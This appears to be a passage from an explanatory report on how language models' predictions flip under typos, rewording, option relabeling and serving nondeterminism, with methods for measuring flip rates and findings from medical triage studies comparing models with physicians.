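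The control experiment gives only weak support for the explanation that broken tokens, rather than longer text, cause the losses. The researchers padded clean problems with neutral words to match the length of the misspelled ones. Accuracy on the padded problems was 66.2%, two points (ten problems in 500) higher than with keyboard errors. Swapped letters broke as many tokens as keyboard errors did, yet accuracy with swapped letters was higher than with padding.

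A larger analysis gives stronger support for a link between broken tokens and wrong answers. It covers 4,160 cases that the open models got right on clean text, at all four error rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of broken tokens was associated with nearly double the odds of a wrong answer. But texts with more errors have more broken tokens and are also harder to understand in other ways, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of broken tokens from that of the other difficulties.

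Broken tokens don't always do much harm. In a test with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, character confusions typical of scanned text broke more tokens than swapped letters did. Accuracy on arithmetic was 91% with the scanning errors, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors leave pieces that were common in the model's training data. Replacing words with others that sound alike, the usual error in speech recognition, broke no tokens and lowered accuracy by two points at most.

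Some of the loss in arithmetic isn't inconsistency, because the errors in the text could fall on digits. If 48 becomes 84, the problem changes and has a different right answer. Among problems that the open models had solved on clean text, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Changing a number doesn't preserve meaning under the definition used here, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem has not made an error.

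Hu and colleagues left numbers untouched, and the models they tested lost much less accuracy than those tested by Zhu and colleagues. On GSM8K, the five open models in Hu's study lost an average of 4.2 points when a typo replaced a character with one from a neighboring key, and 1.9 points when two letters were swapped. The four open models in Zhu's study lost about 13 and 24 points. The two studies share only two models and altered words in slightly different ways, so leaving numbers untouched probably explains only part of the gap.

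When Hu and colleagues varied the number of errors, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell quickly. Accuracy fell more when the errors were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words caused about twice the drop of one error in each of half the words. Context is usually enough to identify a word with one wrong letter, but it may not be when three are wrong.

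They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when more of the clean question's tokens survived (a correlation of 0.79). Doubling a letter or dropping a space lowered accuracy only slightly, because every original letter was still there. Fillers lowered it by 2.6 points on average, more than in the other study. Turning a question into casual speech lowered accuracy more than most typing errors did, and compressing it, as some dictation software does, lowered it the most. Compression can also remove information needed for the answer, so part of that drop may again come from a changed question.

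### Restoring attention or content

Broken tokens could mislead a model by pulling attention away from the useful words or by replacing a word's meaning with something else. Zhu and colleagues tested these explanations by copying parts of the model's internal state from a run on the clean text into a run on the misspelled one. They copied the attention pattern, the numbers that represent the tokens, or both. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

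recovery = (accuracy after copying − accuracy on misspelled text) / (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on misspelled text).

A recovery of 100% would mean copying undid all the damage, and a negative value means it made the damage worse. The tests used 100 GSM8K problems per model, with letters swapped in 10% of words.

| What was copied | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
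| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Correct attention alone made every model worse, though the effect was not clear for Mistral. In the chest-pain message, it would direct the model to where "chest" should be, but the text there would be "ch" and "set". Correct content alone clearly helped only Llama. With both, three models recovered between 45% and 71% of what they had lost, including about 24 of 34 points for Llama.

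Qwen had lost only 14 points, so a change of a few problems shifts its percentages considerably. The experiment also covers just one task and one error rate. Still, the results suggest that fragments do more than distract the model. Reducing attention to unusual tokens instead lowered arithmetic accuracy by up to 31 points. The model seems to need the fragments to work out what the word was. Correcting the spelling beforehand therefore looks attractive, though a corrector can guess the wrong word.

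### Clues that support each other

A misspelling does less harm if the rest of the text points to the same answer. Suppose a triage model starts at log-odds of −1 for "emergency" and each sign of a stroke adds 1.5. A note with three signs reaches 3.5, a probability of 97%. If typing errors make one sign unreadable, the total falls to 2.0, or 88%. With two unreadable, it falls to 0.5, or 62%, and the prediction is still "emergency". A note with only one sign scores 0.5 to begin with, and losing that sign lowers it to −1, or 27%, which changes the prediction.

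Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes an invented test note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A typed decision model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care, and deleting any single word from the note changed this by less than 0.01. Real models don't add up the evidence from each word neatly. When Delaunay fitted a sum of word effects to one model's log-odds on another task, the sum explained only about a third of the variation.

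Delaunay then misspelled 20% of the longer content words in three kinds of text, leaving words such as "not" and "never" alone. Tev1-0.8B, a small typed model, changed its prediction on 3% of triage notes. It changed 17% of its predictions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 28% when the sentence pairs were designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, where one word can decide the answer. At a 10% misspelling rate, 4% of triage predictions changed, so the share of changed predictions did not rise steadily with the number of misspellings.

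These triage results are less reassuring than they look. Delaunay assembled the notes from standard clinical signs and neutral sentences, so they may contain more overlapping clues than a patient's hurried message. Tev1-0.8B was right on only 62% of the clean notes, so many of its stable predictions were wrong. Removing capitals and punctuation changed 11% of the model's predictions but raised accuracy by about three points, so some of the changes were corrections.

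Arithmetic problems are the opposite extreme, because each number usually appears once and can't be inferred from the rest of the text. Zhu and colleagues tested this with problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, while equally long damage to the irrelevant part lowered them by 2.5. The model attended to the resulting word fragments in both cases, but only in the first had they replaced information needed for the answer. A clinical note is more like the arithmetic problem than the stroke note when the answer depends on one blood pressure reading or one dose.

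### Accuracy and size are poor guides

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested whether the most accurate model is also the least sensitive to typing errors. They had 41 open models sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 types, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text, typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for the least sensitive model and 25.9 points for the most sensitive.

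Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the best model on clean text, dropped 11.7 points with typing errors, from 71.8% to 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the steadiest model, dropped from 62.4% to 61%, so the two scored about the same on text with typing errors.

The requests averaged about seven words, so a model has few other clues when one word is damaged. The study used only one random set of errors, and the models' ranking might change with another set. It also reports a drop of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models when the text was converted to lower case, probably because the requests were already in lower case rather than because the models are unaffected by missing capitals.

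Model size is a somewhat better guide to robustness, with exceptions. In Delaunay's tests, pooled over the three kinds of text, misspelling 20% of content words flipped 16.0% of predictions for Tev1-0.8B, 8.0% for Tev1-4B and 6.0% for Nimble-9B ("B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model). But the rate was only 7.8% for Laya-421M, the smallest model in the study, and 10.4% for Clef-Flash-9B, which is as large as Nimble-9B. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise finds that robustness to such errors varies with the model and the test. On one set of reasoning problems, typing errors lowered Phi-4's score by almost ten points, while some smaller models gained slightly.

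### The names and order of the options

Developers can also flip a model's answer through the way they write the options. In a typed decision model, each option has a name and often a definition. If the question is whether a record needs human review, "yes" might be defined as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" as "No human attention is warranted". In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the names but kept the definitions, so that "yes" meant "No human attention is warranted". A model that follows the definitions would choose the same definition as before and return the other name.

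Swapping the names "yes" and "no" between the definitions led Laya to choose a different definition on 76.9% of 1,200 questions. When the names were 0 and 1, the swap changed only 6.5% of its decisions. Jev, the commercial model, changed 32.5% of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 2.1% with 0 and 1. When the researchers repeated identical requests, at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed, so random variation can't explain the effect of "yes" and "no" on Jev.

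On the original questions, Laya scored a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case 93.8% of the time. After the swap, this fell to 23.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Laya was ranking most pairs backwards because the words "yes" and "no" affected its scores more than the written definitions did.

Laya's decisions also changed under edits more realistic than defining "yes" as no. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the options' original names with letters changed 52% of its decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Neutral names protected the yes-or-no decisions in this study, but here they removed information that the model had been using.

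Such changes affect larger models less. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, compared 23 models on 8,742 medical cases, with every model answering without written reasoning. They labeled the options with numbers instead of letters, and separately changed the order of the options.

| Model | Decisions changed by new labels | Decisions changed by new order |
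|---|---|---|
| D3-27B | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Jev-1.14 | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 6.4% | 16.6% |

Changing the order had more effect than changing the labels in every row. Jev's accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points under either change, because the flips toward and away from the right answer almost canceled out. Baichuan, a medical model and by far the largest of the five, changed one decision in six when the order changed, and its accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

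Asking several questions in one request can also alter the answers. When Delaunay added a related yes-or-no question, 15.2% of Nimble-9B's answers to the original multiple-choice question changed. When the added question was unrelated (whether the text was in English), almost none changed, so the length of the request was not the cause. The model processes both questions together, and one can influence its answer to the other. If a clinic tests a triage question alone but deploys it alongside a second one, the test results may not hold.

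### Why identical requests get different answers

A prediction can also flip when the text and the options stay the same. The size of the server's batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

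Rounding alone doesn't explain why the result differs between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the individual operations in an LLM can give identical results every time if the input size is fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how the software splits long sums into blocks. This happens regardless of the type of chip, according to a passage from the company Thinking Machines quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog.

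Other ways of saving time have similar effects. *Vosti* (2026) lists splitting a long prompt into chunks, computing several possible next tokens at once, and storing the results for text that the server has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of reusing stored results by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not vary. The answers still differed, because reusing stored results changes how many tokens the model processes at once. The paper also cites a study in which test scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

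Companies also change their models and software. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a code that helps users notice when the underlying system has changed.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a prediction only when two options are almost tied. A long answer requires many predictions, which makes a near-tie more likely somewhere along the way. A changed token may be harmless, but every later token depends on the ones before it, so an early change can lead the model to a different conclusion.

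Hu and colleagues found that 7.5% of scored answers switched between right and wrong when they sent the same clean questions twice with random token sampling turned off. A typed decision model computes its probabilities in one pass, so a rounding difference can't build up over hundreds of words. On Delaunay's own computer, repeated requests to such models returned the same probabilities to the last digit.

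## How consistency is measured

A consistency test compares a model's predictions on different versions of the same case. The tester chooses cases, writes variants of each one, checks that the variants mean the same as the original, runs the model on all of them and counts the flips, or changed predictions. Some flips occur even when the same wording is run again, and a small test can by chance miss flips that a larger one would find, so the tester has to allow for both. Alkaeed and colleagues followed most of these steps, using 200 medical questions and 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

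### Choosing cases and writing variants

The test cases should resemble those the system will handle in use, because flip rates depend heavily on the task. Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's result on the original wording of each question with its most common result across all wordings. The two differed for 13.9% of questions in a set on factual knowledge, but for 3.1% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions.

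The flip rate also depends on how difficult the test cases are. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French texts and sorted each model's correct predictions by the gap between its two highest probabilities. For every model, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong when the text changed. A clinic that tests its software only on textbook emergencies will therefore get a low flip rate and learn little about how the software handles borderline messages.

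Alkaeed and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two public datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA. Each question has a description, a list of answer options and a known correct answer. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each description in ten ways, which produced 2,000 variants. For example, the model expanded abbreviations, replaced clinical terms with everyday words, reordered sentences, and asked the question in a different form. They instructed it not to change numbers, negations, doses, or left and right. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

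The study measures sensitivity to phrasing, not to noise in general, because exam questions politely reworded by an LLM are very different from a patient's hurried message. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates variants automatically, also adds typing errors, inserts double negatives, and translates a text into another language and back. It can use fixed rules or a model to generate the typing errors, because the two kinds may affect the tested model differently.

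The tester should also record how much each variant changes the text. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) computes a separate flip rate for each strength s:

FR(s) = (cases changed at strength s whose answer flips) / (all cases changed at strength s).

Without this breakdown, a developer could report a lower flip rate than a competitor simply by making milder changes.

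### Checking the meaning

A model's prediction can flip without the model being wrong if a variant changes the right answer. To check that variants kept the original meaning, Alkaeed and colleagues used three models to test whether the original and the variant entailed each other. A variant passed if at least two models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or higher in both directions, with a low probability of contradiction. Testing only whether the original entails the variant would allow "chest pain for two days" to become "chest pain", because the first phrase implies the second even though the duration is lost.

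Two LLM judges and a licensed clinician then reviewed the remaining variants independently. The clinician also re-examined the 23 variants the LLM judges had rejected and restored eight.

| Stage | Variants left |
|---|---|
| After rewriting | 2,000 |
| After the entailment check | 1,776 |
| After the LLM judges | 1,753 |
| After the clinician's second look | 1,761 |

The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the variants that had passed the entailment check, so few bad rewrites got through. But a second clinician might have disagreed. The clinician did not review the 224 variants that failed the check, and some of those may have been sound. If entailment models tend to reject variants that replace clinical terms with everyday words, the check would remove some of the variants most likely to cause flips, and the measured flip rate would be too low.

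A few bad variants barely change the measured flip rate when flips are common. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. After extra training, the model flipped on 114 of 861 predictions, or 13%. Ten of those flips came from rewrites that altered the clinical question or reversed its sense, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 12%. Bad variants matter much more for very consistent models, because if 1% of the variants in a test change the right answer, even a perfect model will show a flip rate of about 1%.

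### Counting the flips

Alkaeed and colleagues took each model's prediction from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A to E, then computed three measures for each question.

- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of the question's variants that get a different prediction from the original.
- Confidence variation (ΔC) is the average absolute difference in confidence between the original and its variants, where confidence is the probability of the predicted option.
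- Worst-case instability (WCI) is 1 if the model is right on at least one version of the question and wrong on at least one other, and 0 if not.

Suppose a model answers a question and nine variants of it, and gets only the ninth variant wrong. MVS is 1/9, or 0.11, and WCI is 1. If the model instead answers A to the original and the first eight variants and C to the ninth, and both answers are wrong, MVS is still 0.11, but WCI is 0 because the model was never right.

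MVS, averaged over the questions in each set, ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 across the models. The share of questions with a WCI of 1 ranged from 15% to 37%. The table gives the results of four general-purpose models on MedQA, the harder set.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | MVS | WCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 0.17 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 0.07 | 18% |
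| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 0.12 | 26% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B has the best WCI in the table, although more of its predictions changed than those of Qwen2.5-7B. WCI does not count a switch from one wrong answer to another, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 71% of the original questions wrong. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model on MedQA, at 72%, but had the worst WCI of all 16 models, at 37%. Ranking the models by WCI alone would therefore put one of the two least accurate above the most accurate. The ranking also depends on the questions, since Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the best WCI on DiagnosisQA, at 18%.

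Changing the form of the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday words caused some of the most flips. Expanding or shortening abbreviations caused few. Patients rarely write in clinical terms, so an average over all ten kinds of rewrite may make software that reads patients' messages look more consistent than it is.

Nine of the 16 models had extra medical training, which did not reliably make them more consistent. The researchers matched medical models with general ones of the same family and size and made 14 comparisons of MVS. Only one difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and in that comparison the medical model was less consistent. If medical training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one significant difference would appear about half the time.

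The researchers had compressed the models to four bits per parameter to save memory, and they repeated part of the test with eight models at 16 bits. With compression, Llama-3.1-8B's WCI on DiagnosisQA rose from 12% to 20%, while Qwen2.5-7B's WCI on MedQA fell from 25% to 18%. A clinic should therefore test the exact version of a model that it plans to run.

### Changes in confidence

In this study, the change in confidence (ΔC) was only weakly related to MVS, so a clinic that watched for such changes might miss unstable predictions. On DiagnosisQA, models with larger changes in confidence did not change their answers noticeably more often, and on MedQA the relationship was modest. ΔC averaged between 0.04 and 0.09, even for models that answered a third of the questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

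This is partly because ΔC compares the highest probability before and after the change, even if the two belong to different answers. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 before the change and answer C a probability of 0.6 after it, the prediction has flipped but ΔC is zero.

This result compares whole models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that, within one model, cases with a small gap between the top two options flip most. The confidence figure itself is a poorer guide than that gap. Qwen2.5-3B had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA but an accuracy of 40%. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-14B's predictions with 40% to 50% confidence were right 51% of the time on the original texts and 34% on heavily altered ones, although their average confidence was almost the same.

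### Averages and worst cases

MVS is an average over variants, while WCI depends on the worst and best results for each question. Faghih and colleagues make a similar distinction with three kinds of accuracy. Average accuracy is the share of right answers over all wordings. Strict accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on every wording, so it measures robustness over the wordings tested. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on at least one wording.

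Best-case accuracy minus strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. Faghih and colleagues call this the reliability gap, which is the same quantity as WCI. In their tests, strict accuracy was clearly lower than accuracy on the original wording.

Worst-case measures also rise with the number of variants. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of causing a flip, the chance of at least one flip is 40% with ten variants (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% with fifty, although the average flip rate is 5% in both tests. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same number and kind of variants.

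Both types of measure are useful to a clinic. The average estimates how many predictions will change when patients' wording varies in the ways tested, while the worst case estimates how many patients could get a different triage level if they chose an unlucky wording.

### Why accuracy hides flips

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. On noisy versions of the same cases, 40 right answers turn wrong and 40 wrong ones turn right, so accuracy stays at 90% although the model's answers to 80 cases (8%) have changed.

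Published studies would report different flip rates for these same results.

| What counts as a flip | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any change between right and wrong | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Right to wrong, among all cases | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Right to wrong, among cases first right | 40 / 900 | 4.4% |
| Wrong to right, among cases first wrong | 40 / 100 | 40% |

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when a right answer turns wrong, and *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* does the same among cases the model first got right. These rates measure new errors but leave out the other 40 patients, whose answers were right only because of how the noisy version was written. None of the four rates includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which MVS counts.

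*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of canceling in a test with screenshots. Three models had to find the right button or field on a web page, given an instruction such as "click the Submit button". The researchers then changed the order of the buttons and the visual style of the page. They tested each model on 390 tasks, with two kinds of instruction, both with and without written reasoning, which gave 4,680 pairs of results.

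| Change to the page | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Significant net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | 1 of 12 tests |
| Zoom at 70% | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | 9 of 12 tests |

The two changes caused almost the same number of flips. Zooming out clearly lowered accuracy, while the new style barely changed it because most of its flips canceled out. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would have thought the models handled the redesigned page well.

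The significance test here is McNemar's, which ignores the cases that stayed the same. If b cases got worse and c got better, it computes

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a result above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5% level. For the new style, all 698 flips together give 4.7, slightly above that limit. But the same 390 tasks appear in all 12 tests, so the flips are not independent and the combined figure overstates the evidence. The new style may have lowered accuracy slightly, by about one percentage point. In either case, McNemar's test can only detect a net change, and a clinic that wants to know about consistency needs the flip rate as well.

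Faghih and colleagues give an even clearer example with rephrased questions. On one set, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 16.9% whether they used its result for the original wording or its most common result across all wordings, yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions. Some of those differences didn't affect accuracy because they were between a wrong answer and no answer.

### Subtracting repeat-run variation

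Sending the same request repeatedly gives a baseline for how much a model's answers vary between runs. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) did this with the prompt, data and settings fixed. Alkaeed and colleagues didn't need to, because their method involved no random choice of words and gave the same prediction each time.

Clinics should repeat the noisy version as well as the clean one. Suppose the software chooses between "emergency" and "same-day", and over many runs it returns "emergency" with probability p for the clean message and q for the noisy one. A clean run and a noisy run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two clean runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two noisy runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

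p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

This is zero only if the noise doesn't change the chance of "emergency". Repeating only the clean message can give the wrong result. If p is 0.5 and q is 1, a clean and a noisy run disagree half the time, and so do two clean runs. Subtracting only the rate at which clean runs disagree gives zero, even though the noise raised the chance of "emergency" from 0.5 to 1. The full formula gives 0.25.

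On short tasks at temperature 0, the baseline variation between identical runs can be very low. Chen and Qian (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three commercially hosted models on choosing the right software function for a request. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed between repeated runs. When the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, the typical spread in scores was 11 to 58 times as large as between repeated runs, so repeating the test with the same wording would have missed most of the variation.

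Testing whether one particular change, such as changing a patient's gender, has a special effect requires a different baseline, because a model's prediction might flip after any edit of that size. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the change with a harmless rewording that alters a similar share of the tokens. If both cause the same number of flips, the test shows that the model is sensitive to wording in general, but provides no evidence that gender has a special effect.

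### The Princeton reliability scores

In a Princeton study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues separately measured how much a model's results varied when it repeated the same task and when the task was reworded. They used 165 general tasks, which involve steps such as searching the web and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. It also attempted five paraphrases of each task, some of which had typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

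For repeated runs, they compute an outcome consistency score. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

A model that succeeds in four runs out of five has a success rate p of 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. It scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.04 if it succeeds in two or three runs. The score of 0.36 is lower than the rate of plain agreement, since two runs of a model that succeeds 80% of the time will have the same outcome 68% of the time.

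With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of erratic models. A model with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its average score would be 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly and some sets of five will come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. Scores from different versions of the study may not be comparable either, because readers found a mistake in the formula in an earlier draft.

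The score for paraphrases is the accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by the accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. Flips that cancel out therefore don't affect it. The model with 900 right answers in 1,000 would get a perfect score (90% / 90% = 1) even though 8% of its cases flipped. The cap also hides any gain in accuracy, though a gain is also a sign that predictions changed.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for all 15 models, and they show that a model can score high on consistency while failing most of its tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of only 20.5% on the airline tasks, but an outcome consistency of 0.761 and a perfect paraphrase score of 1.000. Princeton's page for the newer *GPT-5.2* lists a much higher accuracy of 60.3%, with a slightly higher outcome consistency of 0.795 and a lower paraphrase score of 0.872.

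Rabanser and colleagues found a small gain in reliability over 24 months, which was moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on the general ones. Outcome consistency remained low for all models. The results on repeated runs are better evidence of slow progress than the paraphrase scores, because flips that cancel out can hide both progress and decline in paraphrase scores. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so later models may do better.

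### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test finds no flips in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is the rate at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Higher rates would make it even less likely. The bound is roughly 3/n, so 100 cases without a flip only rule out rates above about 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 cases, because n has to exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.07. Getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

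To keep the upper bound below 1%, a clinic needs more cases if it allows for flips, with 473 needed for one flip and 628 for two. It should choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough.

Variants of one case are not independent. If a patient's symptoms clearly point to an emergency, the software will probably give the same answer to all ten versions of the message. Thirty patients with ten variants each produce 300 comparisons, but finding no flips among them doesn't show that the flip rate is below 1%. In the extreme case, where all ten variants of a message either flip or stay the same together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the flip rate is 9.5%.

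In the medical study, Llama-3.1-8B had an average MVS of 0.07 on DiagnosisQA, over about 100 questions with 878 variants in total. The standard deviation of MVS between questions was 0.16, almost twice what independent flips would produce, so the 878 variants give about as much information on the flip rate as 250 independent ones. A 95% interval that accounts for this runs from about 4% to 10%, compared with about 5% to 9% for one that treats every variant as independent.

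The simplest solution is to pick one variant at random for each case and test at least 299 different cases. A clinic that wants several variants per case, for instance to measure the worst result for each patient, can compute one result per patient and base its uncertainty on the number of patients. The bound applies only to patients and changes like those in the test. If a clinic samples weekday messages with one typing error each, it has no bound for dictated messages or messages sent at night.

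## What tests in medicine, law and other fields have found

A clinic that measures a model's flip rate needs a baseline, such as how often its own doctors would change their advice. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a September 2026 triage study by researchers mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares five models with ten physicians on the same cases, with the patient's gender or the tone of the message changed.

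### Doctors and models on the same cases

The researchers took 1,954 cases from four sources: posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, messages from cancer patients, short scenarios that test clinical judgment, and exam-style cases. GPT-4o rewrote each case in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the tone more emotional ("colorful"), or made it more hesitant. It changed the tone only in the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages. Many of these tone changes were tiny, and one colorful rewrite only added "really" to a post about arm pain after sneezing.

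With the originals, this gave 6,232 scenarios. The models answered the same three yes-or-no questions as in the MedPerturb study, on home care, visits, and tests or other resources. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer was used. The physicians, who averaged 12 years of experience, gave 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians judged each of these, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer for the original text counted as correct for every version.

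| | Accuracy on original text | Change under colorful tone (points) | Change where the physicians' majority held (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | about −5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −15.9 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | about −5 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | about −13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | about −3.5 | −1.3 |

The approximate figures are averages calculated from the study's results for each source of cases. The last column averages over all four kinds of rewrite.

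GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original text, but it lost about twice as much accuracy as they did when the tone became colorful. Llama lost about as much as the physicians. Only about 220 messages had both a change of tone and physicians' judgments, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points. The sample is large enough to show that GPT-4o lost accuracy, but not to rank Llama against the physicians.

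MedGemma, a medical model, was the most consistent of the five models but also the least accurate. It was right 70% to 78% of the time on the unaltered text, while a program that always gave the most common answer to each question would be right about 84% to 86% of the time.

The physicians' five-point loss is probably an overestimate. The correct answer for each original text was the majority vote of three physicians choosing between two options, so at least two of the three were always scored as correct. Different physicians judged the rewritten versions, and their votes did not affect the correct answer, so the physicians' measured accuracy would have dropped somewhat even if the text had stayed the same. The models' answers never counted toward the majority, so the difference between their sensitivity to tone and the physicians' may be larger than the table shows.

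### When the doctors' majority stays the same

A change of tone can give a doctor slightly different information, so a model that changes its answer in response is not necessarily wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians who read the rewrite reached the same majority answer as those who read the original. Accuracy still fell for all five models, and by more than a tenth for Qwen and DeepSeek (last column of the table).

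The study reports an overall loss of 14.2 points for DeepSeek, but the losses it gives for the three questions (0.7, 12.5 and 19.5 points) average 10.9, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

The physicians' +0.8 is weak evidence that doctors are consistent, because the researchers selected cases on which physicians agreed, and in every remaining case at least two of the three physicians were right on both versions. The excluded cases are more informative about human consistency. The physicians' majority answer changed in 10% to 23% of the comparisons when the gender changed, and in 9% to 27% when the tone changed, depending on the question and the rewrite.

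Different physicians read the two versions, and physicians can disagree about identical text, so tone may not explain all of those rates. Suppose 80% of all physicians would ask a certain patient to come in. The majority of a three-physician panel would make the same choice 90% of the time, and two separate panels would reach different majority decisions 19% of the time. Giving the original text to a second panel would have measured this disagreement, just as sending the same request twice does for a model. Without that step, the study can't show how often one physician would change a decision because of tone.

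The models' figures have the opposite weakness. They are net changes in accuracy, so the models' flip rates may be much higher.

The models differed more when the patient's gender was changed. Average accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.4 points for Llama, MedGemma and GPT-4o, by 10.4 for Qwen and by 15.0 for DeepSeek. The physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points on any question. Most differences in accuracy between originally female and originally male patients were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate at judging whether originally female patients should come in.

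### Too much care or too little

For a hospital, the direction of a flip matters as much as its frequency. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the text often made this worse. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the study covered by MIT News, every type of change instead made the models more likely to suggest that patients stay at home.

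Two messages from the 2026 study show that a hesitant tone can shift predictions toward more care or less. In one, a patient with stomach pain mentioned a spicy lunch. All five models agreed with the physicians that the original message called for no test or referral. When the message was rewritten to sound less sure, the physicians' judgment stayed the same, but all five models recommended a test or other resource. In the other, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. The rewrite added two words, "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect". The physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests after reading either version, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the rewrite.

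A clinic can't fix errors like these by making the model more cautious overall. A lower threshold for recommending tests might help the patient who has trouble swallowing, but it would also send more patients for needless tests after a spicy lunch.

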